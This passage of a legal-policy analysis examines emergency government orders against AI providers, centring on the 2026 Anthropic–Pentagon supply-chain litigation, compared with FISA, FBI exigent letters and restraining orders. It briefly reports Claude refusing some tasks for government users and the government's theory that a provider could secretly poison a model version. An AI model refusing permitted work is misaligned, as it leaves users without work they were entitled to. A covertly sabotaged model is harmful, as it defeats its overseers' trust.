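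| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it before exclusion | Notice and a chance to respond come first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action; then they come as soon as practicable |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same findings, and the kinds of procurement action they cover |
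| Check on less intrusive measures | The Secretary must tell congressional committees which ones he considered and why they would not do | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Court | A federal district court, under the APA | The D.C. Circuit only, if the company files within sixty days |

The urgency exception in section 4713 is an emergency power like those bank regulators have, but it sets no date for the later hearing. Neither statute automatically ends an exclusion if a reviewer is slow. The sixty-day limit applies only to the company, so it doesn't restrict how long the court can take.

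The dates below are counted from the formal designation. They come from the California ruling and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, except the date of the Pentagon's June decision, which comes from *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans online |
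| 0 | March 3 | Hegseth makes the formal designation |
| 1 | March 4 | Anthropic receives notice |
| 6 | March 9 | Anthropic files both cases |
| 23 | March 26 | After a hearing, Judge Rita Lin in California blocks both online directives and the section 3252 designation |
| 36 | April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation, but speeds up the case |
| 77 | May 19 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument |
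| 92 | June 3 | The Pentagon reconsiders its decision and reaffirms it |
| 149 | July 30 | Lin hears argument on a final judgment |
| 177 | August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 206 | September 25 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 224 | October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Lin's first ruling, a preliminary injunction, came seventeen days after Anthropic sued. It did not force the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

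The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict. MeriTalk reported that the two rulings together barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

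### What persuaded Judge Lin

In her final ruling, Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, that it denied Anthropic due process, and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She also entered final judgment and vacated (cancelled) the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

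The sequence of events hurt the government. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and the formal designation came on Tuesday. Before that Monday, the Pentagon's records contained no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic.

The government's technical case also failed. Anthropic said in sworn evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

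Officials' behaviour did not fit that theory. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, writing "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin also relied on the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which treats a company's product as essential. The threat was weaker evidence than she suggested, because a government can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it.

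The email is stronger because it leaves the government with a dilemma. If the danger was Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, the email makes sense, since signing would have removed the danger. But Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not openly stated contract terms. If the danger was sabotage, the statute would apply, but a signed contract would not have prevented it.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement decisions to stop buying Claude. The government argued that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael never raised that concern in his memo, and Lin pointed to existing rules that seemed to cover it. The Pentagon's own regulations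 also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who headed research and engineering, wrote it instead.

### Pretext and retaliation

Pretext and retaliation are separate grounds for setting an order aside. Under the APA, a court can reject an official's explanation as pretext if it does not match what the record shows about the decision, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The plaintiff does not have to prove the real motive.

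A retaliation claim depends on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government could win by showing that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech. Retaliation claims matter when the APA does not apply, as with the June export order.

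The government argued that it would have made the designation even if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. This had some support, because Hegseth tied his threat to the contract terms on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal. But news reports had already covered the dispute by then, and Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years without losing the Pentagon's trust. Hegseth's post accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its dealings with the press as a reason the risk had increased. Michael probably did not see criticism as an improper reason, since an official trying to hide a retaliatory motive would hardly have put that in a risk assessment.

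Judges usually review an agency's decision on the agency's own record. Lin made an exception for Michael's email because there was already evidence of bad faith, though she said she would have reached the same result without the email. For the constitutional claims, she could consider outside evidence more freely, including Anthropic's account of how its models work.

She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but held that the designation failed even under "maximum deference" because the Pentagon had no concrete reason to suspect sabotage. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, government lawyers argued at the July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware. This difficulty is real, but it applies to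 every AI supplier, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

On due process, Lin applied the *Mathews* test and found no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. She relied partly on an August 18 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker the Pentagon had labelled a military company. Unless the government shows a specific need for speed, it must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. A written answer could have corrected Michael's belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. The six-month transition also weakens the claim of urgency, though the Pentagon could reply that it kept a risky supplier only because it could not replace Anthropic immediately.

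### The opposite result in Washington

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

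Lin had given similar facts much less weight. The refusals she described occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. By her account, the dispute over the operation involved only a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

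Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. That reading requires no bad motive, so it depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority also said national security assessments call for "more deference".

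Judge Henderson dissented. She read section 4713 as a law against deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that the majority's reading would make a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern. They have a good point, because a customer can buy something else if a supplier openly states what its product will not do, but has no such chance if a flaw is hidden. If section 4713 covers both, interpretation has expanded a power against sabotage, and the Pentagon can use it in much weaker cases.

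The constitutional rulings conflict more directly. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards satisfied due process. The Pentagon answered the request for reconsideration ninety-two days after the designation, close to the ninety days that the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*. But in *Mallen* a grand jury had examined the evidence first, whereas nobody outside the Pentagon had examined Michael's memo.

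Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in mid-November. After Lin's August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

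### Why the courts could examine it, and what the delay cost

Trump and Hegseth announced their orders publicly and in their own words, so the court did not have to guess what they had ordered or why. Section 3252 required written findings, and the government filed its entire record on the public docket. Anthropic could therefore rebut the memo's technical claims point by point, which would have been much harder with classified evidence. The government also kept defending its actions, so the case never became moot.

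Anthropic had the money to sue and a strong reason to do so. It estimated that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A small supplier might have accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of suing.

This success depended partly on officials' carelessness. A more disciplined government could have left out the insults, waited a few weeks and written a longer memo. The requirement to discuss less intrusive measures would still have helped, because officials find it harder to defend a false reason when they must explain why a milder step would not work.

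Nobody has published a full account of what Anthropic lost. Before the injunction, a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Trade associations for other contractors described terminated contracts and products that companies had to re-engineer.

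In August Lin refused to delay her final order by even a week, noting that the government had been under the injunction for five months without identifying any harm. Interim relief can provide this kind of evidence because it shows what happens when the government's action is suspended. Here the evidence was incomplete because the section 4713 designation still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. No court had suspended that designation by mid-November, more than eight months after Hegseth made it.

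## Emergency surveillance under FISA

Both orders against Anthropic could stay in force without approval from anyone outside the department that issued them. By contrast, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets the US Attorney General start wiretapping a suspected spy or terrorist in an emergency before a judge approves. The wiretap must stop after seven days unless a judge has approved it.

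Congress passed FISA after the Senate's Church Committee reported that the executive branch had abused domestic surveillance in the name of national security, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. The House wanted ordinary federal courts to handle surveillance applications, while the Senate wanted a special court. The conference report on the law, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has published, describes the compromise, a court of seven judges, each from a different judicial circuit, chosen by the Chief Justice and working in secret in Washington. More than one judge had to be available at all times. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court now has eleven seats, and a separate three-judge court hears the government's appeals of refused applications.

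Ordinarily, the government applies to this court before it starts surveillance. According to *Issuance of order* in the U.S. Code, the judge must find probable cause (reasonable grounds, well short of proof) to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or agent is using, or is about to use, the phone line or other facility to be monitored. The judge cannot treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of speech protected by the First Amendment. An order against an American lasts at most ninety days, and the government must apply again to continue.

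### How an emergency authorisation works

Section 1805(e) of Title 50 lets the government reverse that sequence. The steps are:

1. The Attorney General reasonably determines that there is an emergency, meaning that the surveillance has to begin before the government could get an order even if it worked diligently.
2. The Attorney General also reasonably determines that the facts would support an ordinary order.
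3. At the time of the authorisation, the Attorney General or a designee informs a judge of the court, who does not yet decide anything.
4. Surveillance begins, under the same limits on keeping and sharing information about Americans that a court order would impose.
5. As soon as practicable, and within seven days, the Attorney General submits a full application.
6. The judge applies the ordinary test, including probable cause, and approves or refuses.

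Without an order, surveillance must end when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. The seven days cover both the application and the ruling, so an Attorney General who files on the last afternoon needs a decision that day. Delay therefore hurts the government, which controls when the application is filed. Under the bank-officer law in *Mallen*, by contrast, the suspension continued if the agency missed its deadline.

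If the judge refuses, or the government ends the surveillance without getting an order, officials cannot use the results as evidence or disclose them in any federal, state or local proceeding. They also cannot use information about an American in any other way without that person's consent, unless it indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm and the Attorney General approves. In 1978 the House proposed a slightly wider exception, for information that "may" indicate such a threat, but the negotiators removed that word.

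This gives officials a reason to check their evidence before declaring an emergency, because they could lose the use of whatever they find. The safeguard is imperfect because agents can't forget what they have heard, and the Attorney General, who authorised the surveillance, is also responsible for checking compliance. Information about foreigners also remains usable outside legal proceedings.

### Urgency without weaker evidence

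In an emergency, the judge reviews the evidence after surveillance begins, but the government needs the same evidence as in an ordinary case. An official therefore can't make up for weak evidence by warning of a catastrophe, even though the cost-benefit formula alone would allow it.

Because FISA's standard is fixed, it would almost certainly forbid surveillance of a person who had a 5% chance of being a foreign agent about to help with a catastrophic attack, even though the formula would favour surveillance. Congress in effect accepted that the government would miss some real threats so that officials could not justify surveillance with frightening claims backed by little evidence. The comparison isn't exact, because probable cause under FISA concerns who the target is, while the formula concerns how likely the harm is.

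The statute does not require the judge to find that there was really an emergency. An Attorney General with good evidence could therefore call a case urgent for convenience, and the judge could approve the application without examining that claim. This may be tolerable for a wiretap, since the government would have received its order anyway. It would be worse for an AI model, because a company that gets a few days' notice can sometimes repair the model and avoid the shutdown. A reviewer of an order against a model should probably examine both the evidence and the urgency.

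Under this design, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to inform a judge on the evening of June 12 and submit a full case by June 19. Without the judge's approval, the export order would have ended on June 19, eleven days before the government withdrew it. The department would also have had to show that it met the ordinary legal test for requiring a licence. Anthropic's customers never got a court to examine whether it had met that test.

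The ban on using the results is harder to copy, because a shutdown doesn't produce recordings. The June order did, however, produce commitments from Anthropic. A comparable rule would release a company from concessions it made while an order was in force if a reviewer later refused to approve that order. Officials would then have less to gain from an emergency order they could not justify.

### From 24 hours to seven days

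*Public Law 95-511* (1978) originally gave the Attorney General 24 hours to submit the application. Congress extended the deadline to 72 hours in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, and to seven days in July 2008.

The U.S. Congress gave detailed reasons for the first extension in its 2001 conference report. Applications were long and complex, staff in the field had to check each sworn statement for accuracy, and both the FBI director (or a similar official) and the Attorney General had to sign off. These emergencies also tended to occur during larger ones that needed the same two people. The deadline for ordinary criminal wiretaps was 48 hours from the start of the interception, whereas FISA's deadline ran from the authorisation.

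The argument about accuracy is the best of these. A judge who hears only one side depends on the quality of the application, so a deadline that forces the government to skip its own checks makes the review worse. The argument also applies to AI, because testing whether a jailbreak gives users dangerous abilities they could not get from other models may well take more than a day.

The second extension came with less explanation. Rockefeller (2008), who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in *H.R. 6304, FISA Amendments Act of 2008, Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* that its purpose was to make the emergency power "a more practical tool" while keeping it within FISA's limits. He did not explain there why three days had been too few. The extension did set the same deadline for wiretaps, physical searches and devices that record the numbers a phone dials.

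Over thirty years, the time that mistaken surveillance could continue before a judge had to rule grew sevenfold, while the probable-cause test remained. Congress also expanded the power by changing the definitions on which the test depends. The 2008 law, for example, added foreigners who spread weapons of mass destruction to the possible targets. A legislature that wants to limit an emergency power therefore has to guard against broader definitions as well as a weaker standard of proof.

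In 2015 Congress added a separate emergency power with a stricter test, for cases in which a foreigner under lawful surveillance abroad is found to be in the United States. An intelligence agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours, but only if a lapse would pose a threat of death or serious bodily harm. The main emergency power has no such requirement. It covers any foreign intelligence the government might otherwise miss, so its use depends more on urgency than on how serious the threat is.

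The 2008 law also set a different default for Section 702, a programme for collecting foreigners' communications without individual court orders. Officials who started collection under it in urgent circumstances also had seven days to send their papers to the court, but the court then had thirty days to review them, with extensions possible, and collection could continue after an adverse ruling while the government appealed. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats were trying to renew it in November.

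### How often the court refuses

Neither of the two main yearly reports shows how many emergency authorisations the Attorney General makes or how many of them the court rejects. The law behind the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* requires counts of applications that the court grants, modifies and denies, but not a separate count of those that began as emergencies. The Justice Department's report for 2025 does not separate them either. Congressional committees get somewhat more information. Rockefeller's analysis describes a requirement to tell them how many emergency authorisations the government made for certain surveillance of people abroad, and what the court decided afterwards.

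In March 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there had been more than 170 emergency authorisations since the September 11 attacks, over three times the total for the preceding 23 years. The attacks made some increase likely, and the longer deadline made the power easier to use. Without the number of refusals, we can't tell whether officials were using the power in weaker cases.

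Better information is available on applications as a whole. Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp, and the headline figures seem to support them. According to U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the government filed 250 final applications in 2025 that included electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified the proposed orders in eight.

The reply is that the real review happens before the final application. The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Judges raise questions, and the government changes the application or withdraws it. The courts' own statistics count these proposed applications and also include requests for physical searches. Of 257 in 2025, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. It therefore changed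 or refused something in 100 of them, or 39%, compared with 3% when only final applications are counted.

The higher figure is the better measure of how much the court does, and it largely rebuts the charge that judges approve whatever they receive. But it doesn't show how important the changes were, since minor corrections and substantial cuts can both count as modifications. It also can't show how many approvals were mistaken, because no independent body decides every case again.

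Emergency applications may get less of this back-and-forth because the usual seven-day preview would use up the whole emergency window. The surveillance is also already running, so some judges may be reluctant to refuse an application when that means stopping an operation and barring the use of its results.

The court sometimes rejects government requests on legal grounds. In a January 2025 opinion, it rejected a surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet FISA's requirements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a redacted version to the public six months later (ODNI, 2025). Such releases depend on the executive branch. In September 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that officials were almost two weeks late in declassifying another of the court's opinions.

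### When the judge hears only one side

FISA proceedings are ex parte, meaning that the judge hears only from the government, because a wiretap is useless once the target knows about it. The judge therefore relies on facts that the government has chosen and written up. If the government later uses the results to prosecute someone, that person can ask a judge to exclude the evidence. Even then, the judge examines the papers without the defence if the Attorney General swears that disclosure or an adversary hearing would harm national security.

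In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported seventeen significant errors and omissions in the FISA applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court approved the surveillance four times, but the FBI had not told it, for example, that Page had previously been an approved contact for another US intelligence agency, which made some of his dealings with Russians look less suspicious.

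A follow-up review in 2020 suggested that carelessness was widespread. The inspector general's staff selected 29 applications and asked for the files meant to support each factual statement. The FBI could not produce the file for four applications, and the staff found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. The Justice Department later judged very few of the errors material, so the findings are weaker evidence of wrongful surveillance than they first appear, but they are still strong evidence that a judge reading only the application would not have noticed the mistakes.

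In 2024 Congress told the Attorney General to issue procedures for reviewing case files, so that applications against Americans would be accurate and complete. It also required the government, where practicable, to bring a request to extend surveillance of an American to the judge who had approved the surveillance. That judge is better able to notice if the government's account has changed or if the surveillance has not produced what the government predicted.

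Another remedy is to bring in someone with a security clearance who can argue with the government. Since June 2015, the court has had to appoint an outside adviser, known as an amicus curiae, when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. The courts must publish the names of the advisers and the number of times a judge made that finding. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to the court's review of Section 702 but limited advisers to the issues the court identifies. The privacy group EPIC was still asking for stronger provisions in June 2026, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*.

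These advisers assist the court and do not represent the target. They would probably not have helped Page much, because the problems with the government's applications to surveil him were factual, and the rule for appointing an adviser depends on a legal question. An adviser who can address only the issues the judge has already spotted is also unlikely to find a fact the government left out.

An order against an AI model needs much less secrecy than surveillance does. The company knows at once that the government has shut down its model, so a judge can hear its side without spoiling the operation. The government could give the company its unclassified evidence, as Judge Lin held the Pentagon should have done, and an adviser with a security clearance could challenge the classified evidence. That adviser should be able to test factual claims. In June, the most useful adviser might have been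 an engineer who could try Amazon's jailbreak on several other models, as Anthropic did after the order.

### The FBI's exigent letters

During some of the same years, the FBI also ran an informal emergency procedure for getting telephone records, such as lists of the calls to and from a number. The law gave the FBI two main ways to get these records. It could send a phone company a national security letter, which requires a senior official's signature and a documented connection to an investigation, but not a judge's approval. (The FBI still makes about 29,000 requests a year this way.) Phone companies could also hand over records voluntarily in certain real emergencies.

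Instead, a unit at FBI headquarters sent the companies "exigent letters". The letters said that the FBI needed the records because of exigent circumstances and had already submitted requests for subpoenas, which prosecutors would serve as soon as they could. As with an emergency authorisation under FISA, the justification was that the government could get the information first and complete the legal process afterwards.

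Fine (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the unit had issued at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, seeking records on more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Some of the letters related to urgent investigations, but many were sent when there was no emergency. In most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

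FBI agents in New York had begun using exigent letters just after September 11, as placeholders for grand jury subpoenas while they investigated the hijackers. Agents from the New York office then helped set up the headquarters unit. Three phone companies placed employees inside the unit, where they could search their companies' databases on request. The FBI agents came to treat these employees as colleagues, and some of the employees drafted the letters for agents to sign.

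Almost everything that makes later review possible was missing. Agents did not record their legal authority or why they needed the records. No supervisor or lawyer had to approve a letter. According to *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), the inspector general's full report, supervisory special agents signed 706 of the 722, although only a small number of more senior officials had the authority to sign a national security letter. The promised subpoena had no deadline, and no judge was expecting it. When Fine's staff asked agents why they had signed statements they knew to be untrue, some said they had inherited the practice or thought someone else had reviewed the letters.

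Agents also began skipping the letters and asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, by telephone, in person and on post-it notes. Sometimes a phone company employee let them look at the records on screen. One senior FBI official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Requests often left out the dates, so the FBI received records covering longer periods than it needed.

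This is one of the clearest documented cases of an emergency measure expanding beyond its original purpose. The FBI first used exigent letters to trace the September 11 hijackers, then used them to search for fugitives and investigate leaks to the press, neither of which met the legal test for an emergency. In one leak case, it used a letter to get reporters' phone records and kept them in a database for over three years. No legislator had voted for this expansion, and no official seems to have decided that weaker cases should qualify. Agents kept using the letters because doing so had no downside for them.

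The phone companies could have refused, but they had little reason to, because the records were about other people. AI companies that received the government's unpublished requests about new models were in a similar position.

The FBI's lawyers learned about the letters in late 2004 and did not stop them. About three years after the unit began, they had it revise the wording but let it continue. After Fine's office started asking questions in 2006, FBI officials tried to repair the record by issuing eleven "blanket" national security letters covering requests they had already made, some more than three years old. The law did not allow retroactive letters, and none of the eleven disclosed that the FBI already had the records. When review comes this late and is done by the people who need the approval, it mostly serves to hide that the approval was missing.

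The legal consequences also differed from those under FISA. An Attorney General who fails to get a FISA order loses the use of the information collected, but an agent who skipped the promised subpoena could still use the phone records. Fine's office reviewed 37 applications to the surveillance court involving numbers from exigent letters and other informal requests, and found five misstatements in four sworn declarations. FBI agents had told the court that the records came from national security letters or a subpoena, when they had come from an exigent letter or another informal request. The Justice Department informed the court but called the errors non-material. According to the *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters*, the department argued that the phone-records law does not require courts to exclude evidence that the government obtained in violation of it.

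The FBI ended the practice after Fine's office published its first report in March 2007. It trained its staff and, by January 2008, had moved the phone company employees out of its offices. It also reviewed the records it had collected and deleted those for nearly 20% of the telephone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

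## Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order is a short-term court order that usually requires someone to stop doing something. It has no force until a judge issues it, whereas the FBI sent exigent letters promising a legal process that nobody had begun. In an emergency, the judge can issue the order after hearing only the side that asked for it. The FISA court also hears only one side, but the target of a wiretap may never find out, while a person under a restraining order learns of it at once and can respond within days.

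### What the judge needs

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders in federal court. The current text, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, allows a preliminary injunction only after notice to the other side. To get a restraining order without notice, the applicant must swear to specific facts that "clearly show" immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard. Irreparable injury is harm that money cannot later repair. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why it should not be required.

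The judge therefore examines the urgency as well as the evidence. FISA does not require this when the Attorney General declares an emergency. The order must state the date and hour it was issued, describe the injury, and explain why the injury is irreparable and why the judge acted without notice. It must also describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 12 would have failed these requirements because it did not identify the danger.

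The order lasts for as long as the judge sets, up to fourteen days. The judge can extend it for good cause by up to the same period again, but must record the reasons. A longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. The judge must schedule a hearing on a preliminary injunction at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost everything else on the calendar. If the applicant does not pursue the injunction at the hearing, the judge must end the order. The restrained party can also ask the judge to end or change the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees.

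If the Commerce Department had obtained such an order on the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic could have argued against it early the following week. The order would have expired by June 26 unless extended.

### When the time runs out

The leading case on when these orders expire is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974). In May 1970 a group of food companies sued a California union local over a strike, and a state judge ordered the strikers to stop. The union moved the case to federal court and asked the judge there to dissolve the order. He refused on June 4, and the dispute subsided. The companies never asked him for a preliminary injunction.

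On November 30 the union went on strike again. Two days later the federal judge held it in criminal contempt and fined it $200,000, three-quarters of which depended on how quickly the strike ended. He thought the order was still in force, partly because he had refused to dissolve it.

The Supreme Court held that the order had expired on May 30, ten days after the case reached federal court, which was the limit at the time. The judge's refusal to dissolve the order came after it had expired and did not turn it into a lasting injunction, because the burden of proving that one was deserved fell on the companies, not the union. The Court added that people who face punishment for disobeying an order should not have to guess how long it lasts.

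Congress first set these limits in 1914 to deal with what a House report called "ill-considered injunctions without notice". The Court said that one-sided orders should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer". The time limit still applied when the union's lawyer got a phone call and a hurried hearing on the same day, though the Court preferred that to no notice.

As under FISA, the order lapses by default, so delay hurts the party that sought it. But the fourteen-day limit protects people only until the hearing, because a preliminary injunction issued then has no fixed end date.

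### Who pays for a mistaken order

Rule 65(c) requires a private applicant to put up security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the costs and damages of any party the order wrongly restrained. A company that stops a rival's product on a bad claim has therefore already set aside money to compensate the rival. The rule exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies.

A provider whose model the government wrongly halted would have no security to claim against, and would probably bear the loss itself. At the invented cost of $10 million a day, the loss would be $140 million for a fourteen-day order and $280 million for one extended to twenty-eight days. An outside customer such as Legion LegalTech would be in a worse position, because it could not claim even against a private applicant's security, which covers only the parties to the case.

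Security also affects who asks for an order. An applicant with its own money at stake has to take the cost of a mistake seriously, while an official can largely ignore it. The government's exemption is still reasonable to defend, because the government sues on the public's behalf and makes no profit from winning, and having to cover a leading AI company's lost revenue in advance could discourage a justified request. A legislature could meet both concerns by requiring no security up front but paying compensation if a court later found the order unjustified. Without such a rule, only the judge makes the government consider how its request could harm others.

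### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret history of US involvement in Vietnam leaked by Daniel Ellsberg, who had helped write it. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Both times the government asked a court for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. US courts presume such orders to be unconstitutional.

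The 1971 dates below come from Kobrick's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019), and most of the 1979 dates come from Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The date of the appeal hearing comes from a Supreme Court ruling published by Leagle, and the date the case ended comes from *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, a September 1979 news report. Day counts start at the first restraint.

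| Step | *The New York Times*, 1971 | *The Progressive*, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Government sues | June 14 | March 8 |
| Judge issues a restraining order | June 15 (day 0) | March 9 (day 0) |
| Judge rules on a preliminary injunction | June 19 (day 4): refused | March 26 (day 17): granted |
| Appeal court | June 23 (day 8): sends the case back for more hearings | Hearing set for September 10 (day 185) |
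| End | June 30 (day 15): the Supreme Court rules for the newspaper, 6–3 | September 17 (day 192): the government gives up |

Both trial judges acted within a day of the government's filing, so a court can move almost as fast as a government department. In New York, Judge Murray Gurfein temporarily restrained publication, reasoning that a short pause would do less harm than an irreparable breach of security. When *The Washington Post* began its own series on June 18, Judge Gerhard Gesell refused to restrain it, but an appeal court overruled him the next day so that there could be a hearing.

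None of the five courts that considered the Pentagon Papers found that the government deserved a preliminary injunction. Yet the *Times* could not publish for fifteen days, because the judges kept the restraint in place during the appeals. An applicant with a weak case can therefore obtain a restraint lasting a couple of weeks simply because the harm it alleges would be permanent.

The *Progressive* order lasted longer for several reasons. Warren had heard both sides before issuing it, and he scheduled the next hearing for a week later. The parties then asked for ten more days to prepare. After he granted the injunction, the magazine asked for a faster appeal. An appeal judge turned down part of that request in June, apparently because the magazine's lawyers had earlier given up their right to a faster appeal.

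### What the judges saw in secret

In 1971 Gurfein held a closed hearing with witnesses from the State Department, the Justice Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He concluded that the government had not proved that publishing "these historical documents" would seriously damage national security. The government then gave the appeals court in New York a secret list of seventeen passages, which the National Security Archive's *Special Appendix Relating to In Camera Proceedings and Sealed Exhibits* reproduces. All the lower courts held closed sessions. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a sealed brief but refused to hear any of the argument in private, with three justices disagreeing.

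That brief listed eleven items or groups of material whose release would supposedly cause irreparable damage. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, later compared each of them with the documents in its *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*. Several concerned four volumes on peace negotiations, which Ellsberg had deliberately held back. The government said it did not know exactly what had leaked, so the courts assumed that everything had. The government warned in the brief that these volumes insulted allies with troops in Vietnam. The Archive found eight references to the three main allies in the volumes' more than a thousand pages, and none of the references was insulting. Another item was a military plan that the government itself later published in full.

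The Archive favours openness and had the benefit of hindsight, but it published the documents alongside its comments, so readers can check its work. The main complaint about the case was haste. The justices had five days from taking the case to decide about a forty-seven-volume study. Princeton University's *The Pentagon Papers Case (New York Times v. United States)* quotes Justice Harlan, who called the Court "almost irresponsibly feverish" in his dissent. Judging by the Archive's findings, more time would probably have weakened the government's case.

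Warren's secret evidence was much more specific. He had the article and sworn statements, some of them classified, from officials and scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article contained design concepts that were not in the public literature. The magazine's lawyers got security clearances and could read this material, but could not discuss it with their clients. The editors and Morland refused clearances, which would have limited what they could publish.

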